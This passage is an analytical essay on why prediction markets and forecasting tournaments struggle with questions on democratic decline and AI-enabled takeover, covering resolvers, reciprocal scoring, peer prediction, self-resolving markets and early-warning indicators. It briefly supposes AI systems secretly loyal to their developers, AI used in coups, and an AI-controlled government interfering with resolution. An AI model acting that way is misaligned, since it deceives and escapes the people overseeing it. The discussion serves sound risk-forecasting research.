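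Historical prices fit this account. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* cites a study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of 1,787 markets on the former exchange Intrade. In markets with more than 100 days left, they found a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, with unlikely events overpriced and likely ones underpriced. *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) recounts that prices on the exchange PredictIt still implied about a 9% chance of an impossibly large Trump landslide long after the media had called the 2020 election for Joe Biden. It attributes the error to fees and legal limits on trading as well as long waits.

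Interest on stakes can remove most of the problem. Polymarket introduced a 4% annual yield on long-term political positions in September 2025, and Kalshi's rate fell from 4.05% to 3.25% that year. Metaculus doesn't have the problem because its forecasters tie up no money, and the problem is weaker on Manifold, which for a long time lent traders its play money.

The cost of waiting and selective resolution push the price of an unlikely takeover in opposite directions, but they don't reliably cancel out. The trader who thinks a takeover has a 10% chance, expects to lose her stake if the question goes unresolved, and wants a 4% annual return over four years would buy Yes only below 1.7 cents and No only when Yes was above 23 cents, so any price between those two is consistent with her beliefs.

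### Did the markets miss America's democratic decline?

In March 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* argued that markets cannot price a slow decline. Its main evidence was that the median of nine forecasts moved only 3 points between October 8, 2025 and March 5, 2026, while experts' ratings of American democracy fell 14 points out of 100.

According to Bright Line Watch, the experts' average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, before the October forecasts, so the two periods don't match. Over roughly the same months as the forecasts, the experts became slightly less worried, and their average rating rose from 54 in September 2025 to 57 in February–March 2026. By July 2026 it had reached 60.

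The 3-point figure also counts changes in either direction, and some of the starting figures are wrong or disputed. The median change is 5 points with the starting figures from the original October collection. Six of the nine forecasts moved towards less danger, two towards more, and one stayed the same, so the forecasts and the ratings mostly moved in the same direction.

A critical reply to the post pointed out that the two scales would not be comparable even if the dates matched. The experts rate how democratic the country is now, while most of the forecasts give the chance that it will cross some threshold later. For example, a country can become much less democratic while the chance of a civil war stays near 3%.

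Manifold's market on whether the United States would still be a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term, the forecast closest to what the experts rate, fell from 61% to 40%, and V-Dem reported the country's downgrade that same month. The fall is weaker evidence for the market than it looks, because a proposed change to the criteria caused an 18-point drop along the way.

The cost of waiting can't explain much of the stability either. Eight of the nine forecasts came from Manifold or Metaculus, where nobody gives up interest on real money. The ninth came from Polymarket, which a month earlier had started paying 4% interest. According to the critical reply, the argument also works in the opposite direction for the least likely events, because if long waits make bets on them overpriced, the markets overstate the danger.

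The experts are also an unreliable standard for forecasts. In April 2025 they expected their rating for 2027 to be 48, but by early 2026 they expected 56, according to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026). Bright Line Watch has found that the experts' forecasts of bad events tend to be too pessimistic, and now publishes an adjusted version.

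Comparing both groups on the same questions is fairer. In summer 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that the president or another official would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028. The adjusted expert forecast and three AI systems' forecasts ranged from 11% to 24%. Metaculus forecasters gave a 17% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026, and the experts gave 14%. Metaculus forecasters also expected the experts' rating of American democracy to fall to 51, a record low, by the end of the year.

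## Who decides the answer, and scoring without an answer

Some questions about AI and political power would be hard to settle even if no regime interfered, because someone has to judge what kind of society people are living in. Forecasters have to predict how that person will decide as well as what will happen.

### Five AI futures and three forecasts

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, describes five ways AI could turn out. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI disappoints much as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI matters as much as the industrial revolution, people use it as a tool, and the effects are mostly good. In AI-Dystopia, the technology is similar but the change is for the worse. Governments and companies watch people far more closely, huge numbers of people lose their jobs while a tiny elite gets richer, and people can no longer refuse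 or subvert orders. In Singularia, autonomous AI systems act like "benevolent gods" toward humanity, and in Paperclipalypse they cause human extinction.

AI-Dystopia is the closest of the five to authoritarian rule, but it doesn't require a coup, a dictator or a dominant company. Several nominal democracies with heavy surveillance and extreme inequality could fit the description.

Aaronson and Barak don't assign probabilities, but forecasters on three questions have. Astral Codex Ten's *Do Prediction Markets Have An Election Problem?* presents one of these, Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), as an experiment. Most forecasting questions have two possible answers, and it isn't obvious how to forecast something as complicated as AI's whole effect on society. Here, forecasters divide 100% among the five worlds. The other two questions are Manifold's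 *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and an older market, Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*

| | Metaculus | Newer Manifold market | Older Manifold market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolver | Metaculus administrators | Manifold moderators, by opinion | The creator, guided by the market's prices |
| Settles in | 2050 | 2150 | 2150 |
| Reward | Points | Play money | Play money |
| Participants | 230 | 77 | 69 |
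| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| **AI-Dystopia** | **24.7%** | **9%** | **9%** |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

In 2025, AI-Dystopia stood at 24.4% on Metaculus at one point and 26.3% at another, with 245 forecasters. The newer Manifold market was almost as steady, at 10% with 73 traders.

The older market has swung much more. AI-Dystopia stood at 31% with 44 traders on Manifold, 9% with 51, 18% with 55 and 9% with 69. Between the first two readings, people traded only about 620 units of play money, less than the 1,000 that Manifold offers a new user. The creator calls the market "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". They plan to treat its prices as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. They may overrule the prices if they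 think traders were mistaken or manipulated the prices.

### Why the forecasts differ

The deadline is one possible reason for the gap between 25% and 9%. A later date allows more time for AI-Dystopia to begin, but also for it to end. Aaronson and Barak say that humanity could move from one world to another, so a dictatorship in 2050 might have been replaced by Singularia by 2150. But the questions also differ in their resolvers, participants and rewards, and in how each platform combines opinions.

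Some of these differences don't apply between the two Manifold markets, which share a date, a currency and nearly the same text. AI-Dystopia is at 9% in both, but Paperclipalypse differs by 23 points, so the match on AI-Dystopia doesn't show that the resolver makes no difference. The resolver could explain the Paperclipalypse gap, but so could the small number of traders or when they traded.

The three crowds agree much more about the technology than about whether its effects will be good. Futurama and AI-Dystopia together get 52% on Metaculus and 45% on each Manifold market. AI-Dystopia makes up nearly half of that total on Metaculus but only a fifth on Manifold. Aaronson and Barak say that people could disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, just as people now disagree about whether modern civilisation has lifted billions out of poverty or is a capitalist dystopia.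 Manifold's short labels don't settle such disagreements, because they distinguish the two worlds by "great advances" and "great harm", and a society could easily have both.

The choice of judge could therefore create the whole gap. Suppose that in 100 possible futures, AI transforms society but remains a tool in 50. Of those 50, 20 are clearly Futurama, 10 are clearly AI-Dystopia, and 20 are debatable. AI-Dystopia has a 10% chance if the judge calls every debatable case Futurama, and a 30% chance if the judge calls them all AI-Dystopia.

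Some traders have noticed the problem. One on the older Manifold market predicted that if AI-Dystopia came about, the market would be "forced to resolve as singularia". Another asked whether more power for the wealthy would count as AI-Dystopia, a question the rules don't settle.

To measure the resolver's effect, a platform would have to randomly assign forecasters to questions that differ only in who decides the answer. Nobody appears to have done this for the five worlds.

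### When one person decides

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in AI security, wrote a question on whether AI has sharply increased the concentration of power or wealth. The copy on Manifold, *Impact of AI has significantly, and discontinuously, increased the concentration of power*, leaves the answer to one person's judgement. That person will consider differences in pay, media coverage and the distribution of power, among other things. The answer would be Yes if everyone grew richer while a few people held all the power under mass surveillance, but slightly richer billionaires and slightly more surveillance would not be enough.

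A person can recognise this kind of change even if no published index records it. But the word "discontinuous" makes the question harder to resolve, because the resolver could reasonably say No if power became just as concentrated through 15 years of steady change. On a copied question, the "I" in the rules' phrase "I'll decide" could also mean either Carlini or whoever copied it.

The Manifold copy stood at 50% for 2027 and 69% for 2030, and had only one trader. New Manifold markets usually start at 50%, so the 2027 figure may not reflect anyone's opinion, and the 2030 figure reflects at most one person's opinion.

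Research tournaments use individual judges too. One question described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. A public statement is easy to check, but Bostrom could change his mind about what AGI means or say nothing.

Under ordinary conditions, most people who promise to settle a question do so. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) examined 6,475 Manifold markets that people created about their own goals. The creators resolved 92.0% of them Yes or No, cancelled 5.0%, resolved 1.3% to a probability and left 1.7% unresolved. This is encouraging, since resolving a market No could embarrass its creator.

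In the markets that resolved Yes or No, people achieved their goals 4.5 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. That gap would grow to 7.9 points if every missing answer were No and disappear if every one were Yes, so missing answers in only 8% of markets can hide a bias or nearly double it. A takeover would give the creator of a market much stronger reasons to leave the question open than a missed personal goal does.

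### Panels of named judges

A resolution council is a panel of people named in the question in advance. Its members study the evidence at the deadline, and their vote or average estimate becomes the answer. *AI safety forecasting questions* proposes using councils for questions that have no other source for an answer. One example is how much the Chinese government will have spent on training AI models between 2024 and 2040, which it probably won't disclose. A council could also judge whether AI had performed an essential task in a coup.

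Several judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. If each of five judges has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if all five rely on the same intelligence report, and it has a 20% chance of being false, the panel will be wrong 20% of the time. When that happens, forecasters who recognized that the report was false would lose points, while those who predicted the panel's mistake would gain them.

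The same list of questions raises a more basic doubt about asking a council how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover a particular AI training run poses. The judges might know no more than the forecasters, and waiting for their verdict would then add little beyond a second opinion.

Apparently no one has published a test of how often such councils reach the right answer. A related design shows how easily people can misread a forecast of what a panel will say. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and asks its members what share of the panel will describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expected 23% to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

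The 23% is the expected share of votes for rapid progress, not the probability that rapid progress will happen. An expert who was certain that the votes would split exactly this way would give rapid progress no chance of being the panel's most popular answer.

The options also limit the views panellists can express. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that even the "slow" scenario describes something close to AGI. A panellist who thinks progress has been much slower can only choose "slow" as the nearest match. Both Manifold markets on the five worlds have a similar problem, although the creator of the older one has promised to round to the closest option or split the answer between several.

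### Predicting another group's forecast

With reciprocal scoring, organisers can pay forecasters without ever learning the answer. They recruit people with strong track records, divide them into separate groups, and reward each person for making a forecast close to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the Schelling point.

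In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie are estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. With no effort they would say zero, after a quick search 100 million, and after serious work 500 million. Each of these numbers is an equilibrium, because if all three people give it, nobody gains by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same figure, their only good strategy is to do the work too.

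A more general model in the same paper assumes that a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize for matching others. Let t be her best estimate of the truth, m the forecast she expects from the others, and α and π the weights she puts on truth and on the prize. If she loses value with the square of each distance, her best report is

f = (αt + πm) / (α + π).

The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, so a forecaster expects the others to agree with her on average. The answer she expects from them, m, then equals her own belief, t, and she reports t. But on AI takeovers, forecasters often know that others disagree. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 20%, expects the other group to say 5%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. She should report (20 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 8%.

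Private information causes a similar problem. Karger and colleagues point out that if each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the whole team has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing it. A forecaster who has read it can therefore assume the other team will take it into account. Evidence that an AI system is secretly loyal to its developer would be much harder to find. If each person had a 0.1% chance of finding it, the other team would miss it about 95% of the time, and an insider who used what she knew would probably lose money.

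### Evidence on reciprocal scoring

The best test of reciprocal scoring so far is a randomised experiment in June 2021, in which Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, a second competed to match a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group had its prizes drawn at random. Compared with the control group's average error, the median error was 0.53 standard deviations lower in the first group, 0.52 lower in the second and 0.34 lower in the control group itself. The difference between the first two groups could easily be chance. On another measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first but still beat the control group.

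The experiment was easier in one important way than a question about world dictatorship, because participants were trying to match superforecasters who had a direct reason to be right. The superforecasters who took the survey were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. Neither group has that reason when a question has no observable outcome.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues gave two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters two weeks to estimate how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate. Their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some later studies broadly supported parts of the ranking, though they found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

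The forecasters were much less accurate about the total number of deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but by the end of September the count had already reached almost 317,000. Someone who had correctly expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 would have earned more by reporting about 280,000, if she knew how the other team was thinking.

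In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. The distortion was small, but these forecasters had no government to fear and no strong political stake in the answer.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used both reciprocal scoring and ordinary prizes with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each superforecaster group then debated the questions with a group of experts, and finally everyone saw other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts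 at each stage after the first, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The organisers promised accuracy prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions they also asked participants to predict their peers' forecasts and rewarded them for accuracy. Asking for both a participant's own belief and her prediction of others' forecasts is better than asking for a single number, because she can answer 20% for herself and 5% for them. But the reward based on peers' forecasts applies only to the second answer, so her own long-range estimate still depends on her honesty and effort.

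By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. On one of these questions, both superforecasters and experts clearly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the result had never become public, both groups could have scored well under reciprocal scoring by predicting each other's low forecasts.

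Choosing better forecasters might not prevent this on longer-range questions. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so two equally accurate people could hold very different views on AI catastrophe. If organisers had to pick one group as the standard for everyone else, they would be choosing between those views without evidence that one group had better judgement.

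In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with reciprocal scores for long-range scenarios and for the quality of questions and explanations. They argue that even if this improved forecasts only one to five years ahead, it could save many lives.

### Rewarding matching observations

Peer prediction is an older method in which an organiser asks several people for their observations and pays each one according to how well their report predicts someone else's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) traces it to a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues, which showed that honest reporting is an equilibrium if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the observations are related.

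Suppose several auditors are checking an AI company's systems for hidden loyalties. An auditor who finds nothing thinks there is an 80% chance that a colleague also found nothing. Under the scoring in an example from *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), she gets 0.92 points if the colleague's report matches hers and loses 0.28 if it doesn't. If everyone reports honestly, she expects 0.8 × 0.92 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.68 points.

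Suppose the company frightens all the auditors into reporting no problems, whatever they find. Their reports always match, so each auditor gets 0.92, more than they got by reporting honestly. An auditor who alone reports a problem gets less. *Theorist Toolbox* describes this as a general weakness of the method, because equilibria in which reports carry no information can score at least as well as honest ones. Later researchers have designed versions that are harder to exploit. The method also fails if one person's observation doesn't help predict another's, because giving a fixed answer then scores at least as well as answering honestly.

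Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that peer prediction usually guarantees only that honesty gives the best average score when others are honest. That isn't enough for someone who needs to reach a certain score to win a prize. They designed a mechanism for observations with two possible values under which, if others are honest, honesty gives at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given score.

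*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. The method scores each answer by how much it helps a judge predict the other participants' answers. If seeing one participant's answer raises the probability the judge gives to another's answer from 50% to 80%, the first participant gains ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47 points. The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium here too, but the proof only considers one participant lying while everyone else is honest, so it doesn't cover auditors who all face the same threat. Comparing reports also can't expose a hidden loyalty that every auditor missed.

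### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market uses a later forecast in place of the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a version in which people enter probabilities one after another, and each can learn from the earlier forecasts. After each entry, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organiser pays all but a few participants according to how close they came to the final forecast.

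If the final forecast is q, someone who reported y receives a score of

q ln(y) + (1 − q) ln(1 − y),

which is highest when y = q. With a final forecast of 10%, a report of 10% scores −0.33, 5% scores −0.35 and 30% scores −0.44. Nobody knows who will be last, so each participant has to predict what a better-informed person would say. Someone who believes 10% might expect that person to say 5% or 15%, but can't expect the later forecast to be higher on average, because that would be a reason to raise her own forecast now. Reporting 10% is therefore her best strategy.

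Experiments offer some support for self-resolving markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews one experiment in which simpler versions were about as accurate as ordinary markets, and another in which they were slightly less accurate. Participants may have answered the question as written because they assumed others would do the same. The paper is still skeptical, because a market whose price depends only on its own later price is a bubble with no underlying value. It also cautions against counting as evidence a market on scientific replications that was right 75% of the time. The researchers paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the results.

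The theory relies on assumptions that a political takeover would probably violate. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) lists several, including that traders share the same starting beliefs, don't care which outcome occurs, and can't affect it with their forecasts. Supporters and opponents of a government care strongly about the outcome, and a forecast that a takeover is likely might lead people to resist it. The last trader also sets the final answer, so a regime that controlled 30% of the accounts would set it 30% of the time if the accounts traded in random order.

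Even honest traders can't correct a mistake they all share. If everyone starts at 2% when the evidence would justify 20%, and censors keep that evidence from later traders, the final forecast will be about 2% and everyone will score well.

The older Manifold market on the five worlds is a much cruder version of the same idea. It closes on a known date instead of a random one, so a trader could wait until the last moment and push the price towards Futurama. The creator has reserved the right to overrule a manipulated price, but can do so only if they are alive and free to act in 2150.

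## Early signs that can be settled before a takeover

A takeover may silence the people who would confirm it, so question writers can ask about events that would probably come earlier, while courts, newspapers and forecasting platforms still work. If officials start using AI to remove voters from the rolls in 2028, journalists can report it and a platform can score the forecasts, whether or not a takeover follows in 2030.

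This solves only part of the problem. If S is the early sign and T is the takeover,

P(T) = P(S) × P(T, given S) + [1 − P(S)] × P(T, given no S).

A platform can score forecasts of an early sign, S, within a few years. The probabilities of a takeover with and without S remain hard to check, so S is weak evidence about a takeover unless S and a takeover are closely linked.

### Administrative disempowerment

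The Forecasting Research Institute's question on "AI-caused administrative disempowerment" is about AI systems locking large numbers of people out of ordinary life. It comes from *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, and the institute later posted it on Metaculus and Manifold. It resolves Yes if at least one of five events happens in any country before 2030.

| What AI systems do | People affected | Duration | Comparison given in the criteria |
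|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze financial assets | At least 1% of the population (or assets worth 0.5% of GDP) | A year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
| Block or throw out votes in a liberal democracy | At least 5% of voting-age citizens | One national election | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a felony conviction |
| Restrict travel | More than 3% of residents | 3 months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
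| Restrict access to the internet or parts of it | More than 10% of the population | 3 months | None |
| Legally restrict access to housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens | A year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

In January 2025, the Metaculus community prediction was 7.9%, based on 16 forecasters, with the middle half between 3% and 23%. Two months later, a Manifold market with five traders was at 34%. In the original 2023 study, eight superforecasters averaged 16% and five AI experts averaged 37%. These groups are so small that the differences may mostly reflect who took part.

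### What would count

The criteria don't define an AI system, which matters most for the first trigger because banks have long used software to flag suspicious accounts. Britain has about 67 million people, so 800,000 accounts would exceed the 1% threshold if each belonged to a different person. If the banks had kept those accounts frozen for a year and the resolver had counted the flagging software as AI, Britain would have met the first trigger without anyone seizing power. The travel trigger is much stricter and would require nearly 10 million people in the United States, about 120 times the number on the No Fly List.

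Someone also has to decide whether AI was responsible. If a program flags an account, a clerk confirms the freeze and a regulation requires it, any of the three could count as the cause. On Manifold, credible sources must report the event. A bank would probably have to explain the freeze to a regulator, but a government that used AI to purge the voter rolls could have an official sign each removal and then deny that AI had decided anything. An official could also blame the software for a purge that people had planned.

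The voting trigger covers only liberal democracies and doesn't specify whose classification applies. V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as one, so traders could argue over whether a purge of American voters qualified. The question may therefore stop covering a country just as its government becomes more likely to interfere with voting.

An AI-enabled coup could also happen without meeting any of the triggers. Robots loyal to a president could surround parliament while banks, airlines and websites carried on as usual. If the president then cancelled the next election, it's unclear whether that would count as AI preventing anyone from "participating" in it. The warning might also come after the takeover, because two of the triggers require restrictions that last a year, and a coup can be over in days.

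One Manifold user objected that the criteria "seem pretty far away" from what most people would understand by administrative disempowerment, which to this user suggested an AI completely taking over a national government through manipulation, blackmail, wealth or deadly force. This is a fair criticism of the title, and the 34% is not an estimate of the chance of such a takeover. But rewriting the criteria to match the title would mean the question could no longer be settled before a takeover, and an AI that controlled a government could interfere with the resolution.

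### How the researchers found their questions

McCaslin and colleagues wanted a systematic way to find short-term events that would change people's minds about a distant risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that estimate a lot. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

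The team turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question, which helped the team choose a shortlist, and then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, but only seven of the eight took part in the later round, which covered most of these ten.

The study's questions that settle in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so a gap this large would arise about one time in 40 if the two kinds were equally informative). For questions settling between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but chance could more easily explain it (p = .10). One popular question, about AI-made films, had 1,023 traders on Manifold, but its score for informativeness rounded to zero.

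### Value of information

The study's measure, value of information, is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their belief about another. Let p be the forecaster's current probability of extinction and c the probability of the early event. Let q₁ be the probability of extinction if the event happens and q₀ the probability if it doesn't. To be consistent, these must satisfy

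p = c × q₁ + (1 − c) × q₀.

The size of a change of mind from p to q is its Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

This is the gain in logarithmic score that someone who has come to believe q expects from reporting q instead of p. The value of information is the average gain over the two possible answers:

VOI = c × D(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, p).

No question can be worth more than learning the outcome itself, which is worth −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). McCaslin and colleagues report each question's value as a percentage of that maximum.

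One superforecaster, for example, gave extinction a 0.1% chance and administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if administrative disempowerment happened. To be consistent, the forecaster would have to lower the extinction estimate to about 0.05% if it didn't.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| New estimate of extinction | 10% | 0.05% |
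| Size of the change, D | 0.3666 | 0.00015 |
| Probability × D | 0.00183 | 0.00015 |

The total is 0.00198, which is 25% of the maximum of 0.00791 for someone who starts at 0.1%. A much more likely event can be worth less. For someone who also starts at 0.1% but thinks the event is 18% likely and would only double their estimate if it happened, the question is worth 1.2% of the maximum.

The superforecasters' average for this question was 3.55% of the maximum, the highest of any question settling in 2030, but most of that came from one person who scored 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Three of those seven wouldn't have changed their estimate of extinction, and one would have lowered it. If the outlier had matched the others, the study's 2030 questions would still have been about six times as informative as the popular ones. The experts also ranked this question first among those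 settling in 2030, at 1.26% of the maximum, and their average depended less on one person.

The comparison with popular questions was also uneven, because the researchers chose most of their own questions for being informative and the platform questions for popularity. As a check, they included two of their own questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the early rankings. These averaged 0.14% of the maximum, about the same as the ten platform questions (0.12%). Two questions are too few to be sure, but much of the advantage may have come from sorting through 75 candidates rather than from the interviews.

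Value of information also measures only what people expect to learn. Many of the forecasters at first gave inconsistent answers, rating extinction together with the early event as more likely than extinction alone. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as they predicted.

### Extinction and dictatorship need different signs

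All these scores measure how useful a question is for forecasting extinction, which the study defines as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. They don't measure how useful it is for forecasting whether people will use AI to take or keep power. A question could be much more useful for forecasting dictatorship than extinction, since a ruler who freezes opponents' bank accounts may not want to kill anyone.

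One of the study's questions could resolve Yes in several ways, including a dramatic worldwide increase in autocracy. It scored only about 0.25% of the maximum with both superforecasters and experts, but someone worried about global totalitarianism would probably rate it much higher. That person would probably give a lower rating to a question on whether small groups will soon be able to make extinction-level pathogens, which scored 1.37% with the superforecasters.

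The same formula would work for takeovers. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI-enabled takeover a 6% chance and an early sign a 10% chance. If she would raise her takeover estimate to 24% after seeing the sign, and lower it to 4% otherwise, the sign scores about 9% of the maximum. No published study appears to have collected estimates like these.

It can even be uncertain whether an early sign should raise or lower estimates of the risk. The experts' average answers implied that extinction was more than twice as likely if administrative disempowerment happened as if it didn't. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, pointed out that a warning might frighten governments and AI companies into acting, and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not expect this kind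 of harm to provoke a strong response. In the institute's separate study of disagreements about AI risk, worried participants did expect warning events that killed many people to lower the danger.

The expert who suggested the event had partly anticipated this objection. The original idea, which McCaslin and colleagues reproduce, was a warning event that caused significant harm and met with an inadequate response, such as "security theater". The question writers left out both conditions. This made the question easier to resolve, but a Yes no longer shows whether society failed to react. A question about early signs of a takeover would have the same problem, since a scandal over blocked votes could lead courts and voters to restrain a would-be dictator.

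In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* put the chance of near-extinction at 34% if administrative disempowerment happens and 8% if it doesn't. The market had two traders, and its prices were barely consistent, since the pair of forecasts about power-seeking AI implies an overall risk of at least 13% and the pair about AI revenue implies at most 13%.

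### The Democracy Threat Index

The U.S. Democracy Threat Index combines the 39 questions in Bright Line Watch's Metaculus tournament instead of relying on a single early sign. Metaculus (2025) built it with the group, which chose indicators in six areas, from electoral integrity to the quality of public information. Each indicator is a question about whether a specific event will happen within a two-year period. The current periods are 2025–26 and 2027–28, and the organisers filled in the answers for 2021–24 afterwards. The index is the average of the 39 probabilities:

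Index = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₉) / 39.

The events vary widely in seriousness. Examples in Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) include criminal charges against journalists under the Espionage Act and a fourfold rise in the president's net worth. The list published by Bright Line Watch also includes sending a current or former citizen to a prison abroad. Another indicator resolves Yes if Kalshi and Polymarket both give more than a 20% chance that a major party will nominate someone who has already won the presidency twice. Metaculus lists 40 questions because it includes one, on how experts will rate American democracy, that doesn't count towards the average.

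According to Astral Codex Ten, the index for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in November and December 2025, began to fall in mid-December and settled at 39%. Scott Alexander suggests that the smooth November elections or a grand jury's refusal to indict one of Trump's opponents may have reassured forecasters. The competition's $10,000 in prize money may also explain the fall, by attracting new forecasters or making existing ones more careful. The competition began counting forecasts only on December 12, just before the fall, whereas the index already existed in October, when Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) described it as recently launched.

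By summer 2026, three AI forecasting systems had also answered the 2027–28 questions. Bright Line Watch reports average forecasts of 42% for FutureSearch, 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was 0.88 on those questions but only 0.30 on the unresolved 2025–26 questions. The lower correlation was largely because AI and human forecasts differed on whether events that had already happened met the criteria. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 3% chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Preseen gave 98%.

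The question on expert ratings is an early test of the Metaculus crowd, which expected experts to rate American democracy at 50 out of 100 at the end of 2025. Bright Line Watch found that experts rated it 60 before US forces captured Venezuela's president on January 3 and 56 afterwards. The crowd was too pessimistic by either rating, but this is only one forecast.

### Who chose the questions

The most common criticism concerns the choice of indicators. On the EA Forum, the commenter Larks described Bright Line Watch as "basically a group of left-wing academics" who had listed things they thought the Trump administration might do. Larks also disputed the organisers' answer that senior Justice Department officials in the Biden years did not override normal procedures to protect the president's family. Larks thought the plea deal offered to Biden's son showed otherwise.

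Metaculus replied that it would reconsider calling the group nonpartisan. It defended the group, saying that news outlets across the political spectrum cite the group's research, that the group has harshly criticised Biden too, and that the group's experts were less gloomy than the public during Trump's first term. It also said the project tests those experts' forecasts against real outcomes. Metaculus didn't address the plea deal.

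Astral Codex Ten raises a subtler version of the problem. Readers can't tell whether the question writers searched harder for Republican methods than for Democratic ones. Some questions about corruption, for example, count payments through a cryptocurrency linked to the president, a method so far associated with Republicans. One Astral Codex Ten reader asked why removing a rival party's candidates from the ballot counts as a threat, but letting large numbers of noncitizens vote does not.

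The choice of questions particularly affects the figures for 2021–24. The list was written in 2025 and reflects what worried its creators then. Fewer of those events would probably have happened in earlier years even if American democracy had been equally weak, so a rise since 2021 is poor evidence of decline. Comparing 2025–26 with 2027–28 is safer because both periods come after the list was written. Alexander expects any partisan slant to fade if the list stays fixed, since the parties' habits will change.

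An organised group could also distort the index by submitting extreme forecasts. Medians offer only limited protection, because newer forecasts count for more. One question Alexander cites, on whether a party will keep an opponent off a state ballot in 2026, stood at 3.5% with 86 forecasters. Thirteen new accounts would hold about 53% of the weight on that question and could set the median wherever they liked if Metaculus failed to detect them. Alexander would like Polymarket and Kalshi to run copies of some questions, since other traders could profit by betting against the attackers.

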